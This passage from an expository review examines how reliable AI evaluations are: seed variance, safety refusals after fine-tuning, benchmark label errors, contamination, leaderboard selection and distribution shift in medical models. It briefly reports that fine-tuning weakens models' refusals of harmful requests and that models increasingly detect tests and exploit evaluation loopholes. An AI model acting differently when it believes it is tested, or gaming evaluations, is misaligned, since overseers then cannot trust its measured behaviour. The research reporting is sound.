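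*Why2Speak* (2026) reports a measure of faithful reasoning for three runs under each of two rewards, which gives a small test of whether rewarding a behaviour makes it more consistent. Runs rewarded for accuracy scored +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, so even the sign depended on the seed. Runs rewarded for faithfulness scored between +0.063 and +0.110. A narrower range would be expected if the reward constrained the behaviour, but three runs per reward are too few to show that it did.

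### A penalty that reduces the spread

One remedy is to reward admissions directly. Feng and colleagues found that this can work while the model still makes some, but a reward can't strengthen a behaviour that no longer appears in the sampled answers. The developer would also have to name and score every behaviour worth keeping.

Their alternative discourages the model from moving far from its starting point when it fails. For each token of a failed but correctly formatted answer, they compare the probability p₀ that the starting model gave it with its current probability p, and add to the loss an amount proportional to

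eʳ − r − 1, where r = ln(p₀ / p)

This is zero if the probability has not changed, 0.31 if it has halved and 0.19 if it has doubled. The penalty has no term for admissions, but it preserves them along with the rest of the model's behaviour on failed attempts.

| Model and task | Spread in admissions, without → with penalty | Change in share solved |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 0.189 → 0.089 | −6 points |
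| Qwen 1.5B, shortest path | Falls to about 30% of its former size | −8 points |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 0.281 → 0.090 | +7 points |

Part of the reduction in spread comes from slower learning. Models trained without the penalty had a spread of 0.139 at the earlier stage when they solved about as many puzzles as the penalised models did at the end. The penalised models' final spread was still about a third lower than that. The penalty also reduced the spread when applied only to the model's failed reasoning, but had no detectable effect when applied only to the few tokens around the report. The reasoning also has to change for the model to solve more puzzles, which may explain why the penalty hindered the smaller models.

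At 7 billion parameters, the penalty also raised the average share of failures the model admitted from 0.32 to 0.80 on the main measure. The gain in puzzles solved is less certain, with a 97.5% interval of 1 to 13 points. It also comes from one model on one task, so a developer can't count on getting the consistency without losing performance.

### Safety behaviour after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on ordinary examples can make a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how much this effect depends on the seed. They fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two general question-and-answer datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, after removing the safety-related questions. They used five seeds for each pairing of model and dataset and saved the model after every pass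 through the data. Together with some further experiments, this gave 150 saved models. Each model's harmfulness score was the share of 440 unsafe requests it fulfilled.

Harmfulness rose substantially with every combination of model and data, whichever seed was used, but the size of the rise varied with the seed. In the most extreme case, Llama after four passes through Dolly, the score was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another, a difference of about 40 requests. The content of the data mattered more than the seed. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on its own answers to the same questions, harmfulness was much lower than with the human-written answers.

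Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, show that some apparent changes in safety are measurement errors. They varied the fine-tuning settings, the safety questions and the automatic judge, but not the seed. Some models trained on multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions also answered safety questions with one letter or word, and the judge labelled many of these meaningless answers unsafe. Their two 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe after fine-tuning as before, so the rise that Fraser and colleagues found may not apply to other models and data.

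### Different answers from one model

Differences between trained models are easy to confuse with differences between one model's answers. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) attributes the first to training randomness and the second to sampling randomness. As with the Atari agents, testing one model more times reduces only the uncertainty from sampling.

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how sampling randomness affects models' answers to harmful requests. Four finished models, each with 7 to 12 billion parameters, answered each of 876 requests 20 times, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. These seeds controlled only the choice of words. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full help. For 18% to 28% of requests, depending on the model, the 20 answers did not all get the same label.

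That figure depends on the number of attempts. If a request gets an unusual label 2% of the time, the chance of seeing that label at least once in 20 answers is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. A stricter measure, which counts only requests where fewer than 16 of the 20 answers had the same label, gives a smaller figure of 7% to 12%. Requests for copyrighted text were especially inconsistent, perhaps because it is unclear whether the models should refuse them.

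Some of the changes came from the measurement. Even at temperature zero, 5% to 12% of requests changed label, which Larsen attributes to GPU rounding and inconsistent judging. Across all temperatures, a single answer from one Llama model matched the majority label 92.5% of the time. One answer per request therefore gives a fair estimate of that model's overall refusal rate but is a poor guide to how it handles a particular request.

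Other behaviour of a finished model can be very repeatable. *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 computer tasks. The model's average score was 90.8%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. It got full credit in all five runs on 42 tasks, in four runs on two tasks, and in no runs on the other six. These results don't show how a retrained GPT-6 Astra would behave, because all five runs used the same trained model.

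Feng and colleagues had 480 answers from each model. Sampling accounts for a standard deviation of about 0.03 in the share of failures admitted, compared with 0.185 between the models. Nearly all the variation they found therefore came from differences between the models.

### What one evaluation says about the next run

These experiments suggest that a safety evaluation of one run says little about the next run of the same recipe. To test that, suppose the results of different runs follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The average gap between two runs is then

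2σ / √π ≈ 1.13σ

For Fraser and colleagues' most extreme case, σ has to be estimated from the range. Five draws from a normal distribution span 2.33σ on average, so a range of 0.09 implies a σ of about 0.04.

| What the evaluation measures | σ | Average gap between two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved, Qwen 1.5B | 0.047 | 0.05 |
| Failures admitted, Qwen 1.5B | 0.185 | 0.21 |
| The same with the penalty | 0.089 | 0.10 |
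| The same with PPO | 0.047 | 0.05 |
| Unsafe requests fulfilled, Llama on Dolly | about 0.04 | 0.04 |

The inference is sound for admissions in Feng and colleagues' main experiment, where a developer who measured a rate of 0.80 in one run could easily get 0.50 in the next. It is too strong for harmfulness after fine-tuning, where runs differ by only a few points even in the worst case, and it fails completely for the sentence tied to marker A. How much one evaluation reveals depends on the behaviour and the recipe, and a developer can't find out from a single run. Two runs may not be enough either, because with a σ of 0.185 they would agree to within 0.05 by chance about 15% of the time.

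A developer usually releases one particular model and can test that model directly. If it admits 90% of its failures in a good test, it doesn't matter to users that a model trained with another seed would have admitted 26%. A developer with the budget for several training runs could release the model that admits failure most often.

Test results may not hold when the tested model is not the one people use. A developer might save time by running a long safety evaluation on a half-trained model, but in Feng and colleagues' experiment the ranking halfway through training barely predicted the final ranking. Retraining for an update also creates a new model, even if the data and seed stay the same. Feng and colleagues used the same seed on two types of GPU and got one model that admitted 79% of its failures and another that admitted 20%.

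Researchers face the problem whenever they claim that one training method is safer than another. Fraser and colleagues found that Llama models were more harmful on average at a higher temperature, but the results for different seeds overlapped so much that a team that fine-tuned only one model might have concluded the opposite.

Fine-tuning by customers is the hardest case for a developer, because each customer makes a new model with its own data and seed after the developer has finished its safety evaluation. The developer can fine-tune a few copies on typical data to estimate how much safety behaviour changes, but only the customer can test the resulting model.

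## What a few curated test sets can and cannot show

Even when a developer tests the exact model that people will use, the results depend on the quality of the test set, which can be faulty in at least five ways. Researchers may have adjusted their models to it over the years (overfitting through reuse). Its answer key may contain mistakes. Its questions may have leaked into the training data (contamination). Models may score so close to perfect that it is hard to tell them apart (saturation). Finally, the test may accurately measure something that users don't need.

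| Fault | Effect on the score | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting through reuse | Too high, especially for models tuned longest on the test | Build a new test set in the same way |
| Wrong labels | Usually too low, but higher for models that repeat the mistakes | Have several people relabel suspicious examples |
| Contamination | Too high for models that saw the questions | Write new equivalent questions, or probe the model for memorised answers |
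| Saturation | Near the maximum for every good model | Compare the gaps between models with the test-set error and the label errors |
| Wrong target | Possibly accurate, but beside the point | Measure what users need and see whether the results agree |

### How few datasets the field uses

A fault in one test set does more damage when a whole field relies on it. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, examined 26,691 papers from Papers With Code, a public catalogue of machine learning research. The papers covered 133 tasks, such as sentiment analysis and face recognition. For each task, they calculated a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. If papers used dataset i a total of xᵢ times, and x̄ is the average over n datasets, then

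G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

They multiplied this by n/(n − 1) to correct for small samples. The result is 0 if papers use all datasets equally and 1 if they all use the same one. For example, a task with five datasets that papers used 55, 25, 10, 5 and 5 times has a coefficient of 0.60. The median across tasks in 2020 was also 0.60. After allowing for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015. The rise was slower in language processing.

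For most tasks, the majority of papers used datasets built for a different task. Researchers now regularly test image generators on ImageNet, for instance, which began as a test of recognising and locating objects. They borrowed datasets even though, for most tasks, they had created more than they had borrowed. The dominant datasets came from a handful of elite institutions.

These figures support Lavin and colleagues' remark about "a handful of curated datasets", at least up to 2020. They don't show that the popular datasets are bad.

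### Mistakes in the answer key

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for wrong labels in ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound. Checking every label by hand would have cost too much, so they used trained models to pick out suspect labels. Their method estimates how often examples of one class carry the label of another (a tiger, for example, is more likely to be labelled a cheetah than a CD player). It uses these estimates to calculate an expected number of errors, then selects that many examples, starting with those where the model's probability for the given label falls furthest below its probability for some other label.

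Five paid workers examined each suspect label, except in the two largest datasets, where they examined a random sample. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it. On average, 51% of the suspect labels examined were wrong.

The error rate ranged from 0.15% in MNIST, the set of handwritten digits, to about 10% in QuickDraw, a collection of quick sketches. The average was at least 3.3%, and it could be higher because nobody checked the examples that the models had not flagged.

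In ImageNet, the workers rejected 2,916 of 50,000 labels, or 5.8%. For 1,428 of these images, most workers agreed on a different label. For 597, they thought both labels fitted, for 293 they thought neither did, and for 598 they reached no majority. A model that recognised everything correctly would lose about 2.9 percentage points of accuracy on the 1,428 clear mistakes alone.

Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting or removing the label errors did not change how models ranked on ImageNet or CIFAR-10. On the mislabelled examples, however, larger models predicted the wrong labels more often and the corrected labels less often than smaller models did. Many of the mistakes were systematic, so larger models could learn them.

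That could mislead a developer whose data contain more errors than ImageNet does. Northcutt and colleagues simulated such data by raising the share of mislabelled examples in the test set. An increase of 6% was enough for ResNet-18, a small network, to beat the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels, which a developer with only the original labels would not have known.

### New test sets for old benchmarks

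By 2019, researchers had been comparing image classifiers on the same ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test pictures for almost a decade. They did not train on those pictures, but they often kept a change to a model because it raised the test score. Some of those gains could have come from chance and applied only to those pictures. Over many such choices, test scores could have risen well above the models' accuracy on new pictures of the same kind.

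Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested this by building new test sets with the original procedures. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 images from the same larger collection as the original set. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 Flickr photographs uploaded in a similar period to the originals and gave paid workers nearly the same instructions. They then tested models from about a decade of research, along with two methods that predate modern image networks (random features for CIFAR-10 and Fisher vectors for ImageNet).

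| Model | Original test | New test | Drop in points | Rank, original → new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 1 → 1 |
| CIFAR-10, random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 31 → 31 |
| ImageNet, best | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1 → 3 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 64 → 64 |
| ImageNet, Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 | 65 → 65 |

Every model did worse, and a drop of this kind is what overfitting through reuse would produce. But it could have other causes. The change in a model's error rate splits into three parts:

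old test error − new test error = (old test error − true error on the old source) + (true error on the old source − true error on the new source) + (true error on the new source − new test error)

The first part is the effect of reuse, and the second is any difference in difficulty between the two sources. The third is the effect of chance in which new pictures ended up in the test, which is usually no more than one point with 10,000 pictures.

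Comparing many models makes it possible to separate the effect of reusing a test set from a difference in difficulty. Newer models had a larger advantage over older ones on the new pictures than on the original ones. Each point that a model had gained on the original test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 points on the new ImageNet test, and the models ranked almost as before. If reuse had inflated the scores, the newer models' advantage should have shrunk, because they came after more years of tuning on the same pictures.

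The growing advantage does not necessarily mean that newer models cope better with new pictures. A model at 98% gets few pictures wrong and has few borderline cases to lose. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model in which each picture has a difficulty τ, each classifier has a skill s, and the chance of a correct answer is

Φ(s − τ)

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve, which rises from 0 to 1. If new pictures are harder by the same amount for everyone, every classifier falls by the same distance on the scale Φ⁻¹(accuracy). On that scale, the two CIFAR-10 models in the table both fell by about 0.45, although one lost 2.9 points and the other 12.5. On ImageNet, the best model fell by 0.36 and AlexNet by 0.31. A uniform rise in difficulty therefore fits most of the pattern, with room for a small effect of reuse on ImageNet.

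Reuse may have done little harm because chance has little effect on scores when a test set is large. If a thousand models each had a true accuracy of 95%, the best score among them on 10,000 pictures would be only about 0.7 points too high. The models Recht and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 also made many of the same errors, so their scores would differ even less by chance. However, the experiment can't rule out that reuse inflated every model's score by a similar amount, since that would not change the slope or the ranking.

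### Why the new pictures were harder

To build the new ImageNet test, Recht and colleagues showed each candidate picture, in a grid of 48, to at least ten workers, who selected the pictures that showed a given object. The share of workers who selected a picture is its selection frequency, a rough measure of how easily people recognise the object. The researchers used these frequencies to build three versions of the test.

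| How they chose the pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original test | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Highest available | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three versions had correct labels and came from the same pool of photographs, yet the models' average accuracy varied by 14 points across the versions. Accuracy on a curated test evidently depends heavily on how its makers chose among acceptable pictures.

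The first version, which gave the scores in the earlier table, should have been about as hard as the original test, whose average selection frequency was 0.71. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that it was not, because ten workers measure selection frequency imprecisely. They explain the problem with two piles of coins, one of coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that landed heads every time, about one in a thousand. These coins have the same record as the rigged ones, but about half of their next flips will be tails.

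The original ImageNet pictures had already passed a selection for being easy to recognise, and the new candidates had not. A candidate with a high measured frequency was therefore more likely to owe it to chance. In a simplified version of the process, with n workers per picture, the distribution of true selection frequencies in the new test is a mixture:

n / (n + α + β) · (original test) + (α + β) / (n + α + β) · (unselected candidates)

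Here α and β describe how the candidates' true frequencies are spread. With ten workers and α = β = 2, the values in one of the paper's illustrations, 71% of the mixture resembles the original test, and the rest resembles the unselected candidates, which are harder. More workers would reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

Engstrom and colleagues then had 40 workers rate each picture. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original pictures and 80.7% for the new ones. After they corrected for this difference, the estimated drop in accuracy shrank from 11.7 points to 3.6, with a margin of 1.5 points. The remaining drop could come from reuse, other differences between the pictures, or both, so reuse explains at most a small part of the original drop on ImageNet.

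### Picking the best of many leaderboard entries

Reuse can do more harm when a company submits many versions of a model and publishes only one score. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which anyone can enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a score s for each model, so that the chance of A beating B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((s_B − s_A)/400))

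A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the votes, while a lead of 10 points means winning only about 51%.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed two million of these contests. They found that some companies tested several unreleased versions privately and did not have to publish all the scores. They counted 27 private versions that Meta tested from January to March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten that Google tested in the same months. If a company releases the version with the highest score, luck inflates that score, as it does when a researcher reports only the best of several runs.

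To demonstrate the effect, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. It scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked in between. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two scores have overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference is within the expected noise. That is true, but picking the highest of several scores takes advantage of this noise. The intervals extend about 21 points each way. If they are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and the highest score among 27 identical models would be about 22 points too high on average.

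The two sides disagree about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues describe their simulation's result inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena points out that the simulated gain depends on how much the versions differ, which the researchers chose themselves. Its own analysis gives a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. That is smaller than the 22 points above, probably because more votes make each score less noisy.

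If luck inflated a model's score, the inflation fades as new votes arrive after the model's release. LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

New votes don't remove the advantage of choosing among versions that really differ. Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of a larger model, both of which had done well in internal tests. The versions scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. LMArena argues that it is good to help developers find their best model. This does help the developer's product, but it makes the comparison between companies less fair if one company tried 27 versions and another tried one. LMArena says that any developer may test as many versions as its capacity allows, but Singh and colleagues found no private versions from academic laboratories.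 Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since LMArena runs the leaderboard and several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on it.

Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, makes the different objection that the unpublished scores would have helped the public judge how well a company builds models in general. LMArena's first reply did not address the loss of that information.

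Developers who receive many of the leaderboard's prompts can also train on them. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model with varying shares of leaderboard data and tested it on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts drawn from the leaderboard. Raising the share from 0% to 70% increased the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replies that ArenaHard uses a language model as the judge, so the result doesn't measure a gain on the leaderboard itself. The experiment still shows that training on material resembling a test can greatly improve the score on that test without a similar improvement elsewhere.

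### Contamination

Language models learn from enormous amounts of public text, which may include the questions in a public test. Suppose a model would answer a share a of the questions correctly without having seen them, and it has memorised the answers to a share c chosen at random. Its score is then

a + c(1 − a)

A model that would score 60% on new questions would score 68% on a test of the same difficulty if it had memorised a fifth of the answers.

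In 2024, researchers at Scale AI applied this idea by writing GSM1k, new arithmetic word problems designed to match GSM8K, a popular public test of school mathematics. Several families of models did noticeably worse on the new problems, while many others, including the leading models of the time, showed little difference. Like the new ImageNet test, this comparison depends on the new questions being as difficult as the old ones. If all models' scores drop equally, the new questions may be harder. A drop limited to some models is better evidence of contamination, especially if models trained before the old test was published do not show it.

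Developers can also look for memorised answers directly. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes such an investigation of SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test of 500 problems from public software projects. A model receives a description of a fault and the code from before programmers fixed it. It passes if its repair satisfies hidden tests, which check that the fault is gone and that everything else still works.

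OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. GPT-5 could see the original repair, so a separate model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer. All three models could reproduce details of some problems or their repairs. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced parts of a problem's description and the exact change to the code when given only the problem's identification number.

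The hidden tests were faulty too, although three experts had reviewed each problem when OpenAI created the set in 2024. OpenAI later audited 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests accepted only a particular way of writing the repair. One required a function called get_annotation, which the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

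These percentages apply only to problems that o3 found difficult, so they can't be extended to the other 362 problems. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 problems, or 16.4% of the whole set. If those 82 are close to impossible without inside knowledge, a model without that knowledge could score at most about 84%. The best published score was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier.

Faulty tests lower the score and contamination raises it, so a benchmark can have both problems and still produce a believable score. In OpenAI's analysis, GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that should have been almost impossible. For one, the tests required a setting called edit_only that the description did not specify. The model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced this setting. The model may have learned this from public release notes rather than from the benchmark, and a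 well-informed programmer might have known it too. Even so, the model had information that the description should have supplied.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and asked other developers to do the same. It recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder cases of contamination and no model that could recite a complete fix. Its investigation showed that models had seen some of the problems, but it did not measure how much this raised any model's score.

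### When scores run out of room

As scores approach the maximum, the remaining errors may come more from the test than from the models. The best methods reach about 99.87% accuracy on MNIST, or about 13 errors in 10,000 test images. Northcutt and colleagues found 15 wrong or disputed labels in the same test set. A model that gained another tenth of a point might only be better at predicting the incorrect labels.

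Even with perfect labels, a saturated test is a poor way to compare good models. If two models have true accuracies of 98% and 99%, the difference between their scores on 500 separate questions has a standard error of about 0.8 points, nearly as large as the difference itself. Yet the weaker model makes twice as many mistakes, which could matter a lot to someone who uses it every day.

The usual response is to write harder questions. These separate the leading models' scores again, but they don't show whether a model is dependable on easy tasks. The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describes leading systems as "jagged" because they can answer expert science questions but struggle to count the objects in a picture.

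### Right once and right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of easy questions to measure consistency. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the colour of the third letter in each word of a neon sign. The test has 544 questions in 136 families of four. Each family contains one original question and three variations with different wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

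Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models and scored them in several ways. The ordinary score is the share of questions a model gets right on a single try. The strictest score counts a family of question variations only if the model is consistently right across repeated tries and variations. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 85.8% on the strictest score, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. When one success in four tries was enough, all five reached 100%, so their failures look more like inconsistency than a complete lack of the skill.

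The two scores can differ so much because the stricter one requires 16 correct answers, from four tries at each of four questions. If errors were independent, a model with 97% accuracy would get all 16 right only about 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The actual average is much higher, at 85.8%, because the errors cluster in certain families and the models are reliable on the rest. A user who knew which kinds of question caused trouble could avoid many of the failures.

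Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers across the test, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text and symbols.

A single-try score of 97% accurately estimates how often one answer to these questions will be right, but it is misleading if read as the chance that a model will handle the same kind of task correctly every time. The single-try score may be enough for a person who checks each answer, but someone running an automated process that repeats a task all day needs to know how likely the model is to be right every time.

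Users asking ordinary easy questions would probably see fewer failures than the strict score indicates. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models, all older than the best ones tested, had failed it at least once in four tries. They also chose questions on which a failure would look absurd. The test therefore contains more questions that models tend to fail than a random sample of easy questions would.

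An ordinary score can miss more than consistency. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, even perfect questions measure only its behavior during tests. Evaluations on real work can also reveal needs that short questions leave out.

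### What curated tests do well

A laboratory with little money can download a fixed test set and compare its method with everyone else's, because a richer institution has already paid to collect and label the data. Koch and colleagues also credit benchmarks with giving researchers a shared goal and a single agreed measure of progress. Researchers can then settle many questions faster than through peer review. Nguyen (2026) points out in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that standard datasets also let others quickly confirm or refute a result.

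A test set's rankings can be more trustworthy than its scores. In Recht and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on ImageNet fell by more than ten points, but a model that had been far ahead stayed far ahead. The order also did not change when Northcutt and colleagues corrected thousands of labels. A developer could therefore have relied on the original test to choose between an old classifier and a much better one, but not to estimate how often the better one would be wrong.

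Rankings are less dependable when the scores are close. The models in first and fourth place on the original ImageNet test were 0.4 points apart. On the new test, their rounded accuracies were equal, and the model that had been fourth ranked first. The evidence for stable rankings also comes from image classifiers tested on new pictures of the same kind, so it doesn't extend to a leaderboard where some companies choose among many versions of their models, or to a programming test whose answers some models have memorised.

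A fixed test can also show that an old result no longer applies. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) repeated the experiments behind 50 well-known claims about language models on 20 newer models. By September 2026, 44% of the effects had largely disappeared, 34% had weakened, 16% persisted and 6% had grown stronger. One of the original experiments, from 2023, found that 55% of the references in literature reviews written by ChatGPT were fake. Given the same prompts, the recent models rarely invented references, though some still did.

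## Why performance drops between testbed and operation

A test set with correct labels and unseen questions can still poorly predict how a model will perform in a clinic or on a road, because the cases there differ from those in the test. This difference between development and use is called distribution shift. It explains only part of the drop in performance after deployment. Sometimes the test score overstated the model's ability, or the test didn't measure something users need.

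### What can change

Write P(x, y) for how often input x and correct answer y occur together during development, and Q(x, y) for the same frequency in use. Probability theory gives two ways to split either of them:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

Here P(y | x) is the probability of answer y once the input x is known.

In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but a given input still calls for the same answer as before:

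P(x) ≠ Q(x), while P(y | x) = Q(y | x)

Suppose an eye classifier is right on 98% of sharp photographs and 80% of blurred ones. If 5% of the test photographs are blurred, the classifier scores 97.1%. In a dim clinic where 40% are blurred, it scores 90.8%, although the classifier itself hasn't changed. A developer who knows the new mix can predict this drop by reweighting the old test results. Reweighting can't help with a camera that contributed no test photographs, because there are no results to reweight.

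In label shift, the outcome rate changes, but the cases with each outcome look the same as before:

P(y) ≠ Q(y), while P(x | y) = Q(x | y)

A disease may be common among a specialist's patients and rare among people in a screening programme, yet look the same in everyone who has it.

In concept shift, the relation between input and answer changes:

P(y | x) ≠ Q(y | x)

After house prices rise, a house of the same size on the same street sells for more, so a model trained on old sales predicts too low a price even for inputs it has seen many times. Similarly, ink around a mole is no longer a sign that the mole is suspicious in a clinic that marks every mole. The developer needs new labels because the old ones no longer apply.

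These changes often occur together. A new hospital may have different cameras, sicker patients and a different rule for what counts as disease. Label shift also changes P(x) and P(y | x), because when a disease is rarer, more inputs look healthy and a patient with a given symptom is less likely to have it.

### One detector at two base rates

Label shift can ruin a detector's alarms without affecting the detector. Take one with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and give it 10,000 cases.

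| | Half the cases positive | 2% of cases positive |
|---|---|---|
| Positive cases | 5,000 | 200 |
| Correct alarms | 4,500 | 180 |
| False alarms | 500 | 980 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 90% | about 16% |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 90% |

If π is the share of positive cases, the share of alarms that are correct is

sensitivity · π / [ sensitivity · π + (1 − specificity) · (1 − π) ]

Sensitivity uses only positive cases and specificity only negative ones, so neither depends on π. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal the problem either. At the 2% rate, a program that never raised an alarm would be 98% accurate.

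A developer who knows the new rate can correct the probabilities the model reports:

new odds = old odds × (odds of a positive case in use / odds of a positive case in development)

When half the cases are positive, the odds that an alarm is correct are 9 to 1. When only 2% are positive, the odds of a positive case are 1 to 49 before an alarm and 9 to 49 after one, which is a probability of about 16%. Correcting for the lower rate makes the stated risk accurate, but the 980 false alarms remain. For half the alarms to be correct at the same sensitivity, specificity would have to rise to about 98.2%.

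The eye classifier by Gulshan and colleagues shows a milder form of the same effect. At its strict threshold, 80% of its alarms on the first test set were correct (617 of 767), and 7.8% of the cases in that set were referable. If 28.1% had been referable, as in the development photographs, about 95% of alarms would have been correct at the same sensitivity and specificity.

### Shift or a faulty test

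When a model does worse in use, part of the drop may come from a shift in the data, and part from a test score that was too high. Chance can inflate a score, and so can faults in the test, such as patients who appear in both the training and test sets, or an input recorded after doctors had made the diagnosis. If a fresh sample from the original source also gives a low score, the test score was too high even for that source. Drawing a fresh sample fairly is hard, as the replication of ImageNet showed.

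Most field studies test a model only in the new setting, so they can't show how much of its poor performance comes from the change of setting and how much from weaknesses it already had. *Predicting complications in hypertensive disorders of pregnancy* (2025) tested a model for pregnancies with dangerously high blood pressure on patients in Ghana, where it performed poorly. The study lists differences in patients, treatment and data collection as possible reasons, all of which are shifts between settings. It also lists poor modelling choices and missing predictors, which could have weakened the model in its original setting too. Separating these causes would require testing the model on new patients from the place where it was developed.

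### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment matters. Epic, which sells electronic health records, built a model that repeatedly scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model, for which Epic had reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Its AUC was 0.63. At an alert threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model caught 843 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis (33%). It raised alerts in 6,971 stays and was correct in 12% of them.

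Sepsis occurred in only 6.6% of stays, which accounts for some of the false alarms. At that rate, only 39% of alarms would be correct even for the 90% detector from the example above. But the low rate can't explain the lower AUC, because label shift alone leaves the AUC unchanged. Epic's evaluation and Michigan's must also have differed in some other way, either in the patients or in the method.

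The model raised alerts in 18% of stays and false alerts in about 16%. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) mistakenly gives 18% as the share of patients with incorrect alerts.

Doctors had often recognised sepsis before the model did. Wong and colleagues found that the model flagged 183 patients (7% of sepsis cases) who had not received antibiotics in time. These are the patients an alert could have helped, and neither the AUC nor the sensitivity shows how many there were.

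In 2022 the health news outlet STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model, changed its definition of when sepsis begins and advised hospitals to train it on their own data before use. A later Michigan study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), found that the original model's AUC was 0.87 when the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, but 0.62 when they counted only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. Late predictions are easier because by then the record contains the doctors' tests and treatments. An evaluation that included them would have given a high score in any hospital, so at least some of the model's apparent decline may come from an easier test rather than from a change of patients.

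### Eye screening in Thailand

The Thai clinics' photographs were worse than the ones Google had used in development, which is a covariate shift. The shift mainly led to rejected images rather than wrong diagnoses. Beede and colleagues counted 393 rejections among the first 1,838 images.

In the later Indian figures, 20.9% of photographs were ungradable and sensitivity on the rest was 97.0%. If severe disease were equally common in gradable and ungradable photographs, the system would correctly flag only about 77% of all severe cases (0.791 × 0.970).

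### A maternal-risk model on Nigerian records

A study in the *Journal of Future Artificial Intelligence and Technologies* tested a model that sorts pregnant women by health risk, mostly using ordinary measurements such as age, blood pressure, blood glucose and temperature. Its makers trained the model, which combines three kinds of classifier, on public datasets from Asia. The researchers then ran it on 382 records from three hospitals in southwestern Nigeria, as Yesil (2026) reports in *Asian AI models fail in Nigerian maternal care*.

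| Measure | Held-out test | Nigerian records |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.964 | 0.865 |
| Sensitivity at 80% specificity | 95.7% | 74.5% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.045 | 0.234 |

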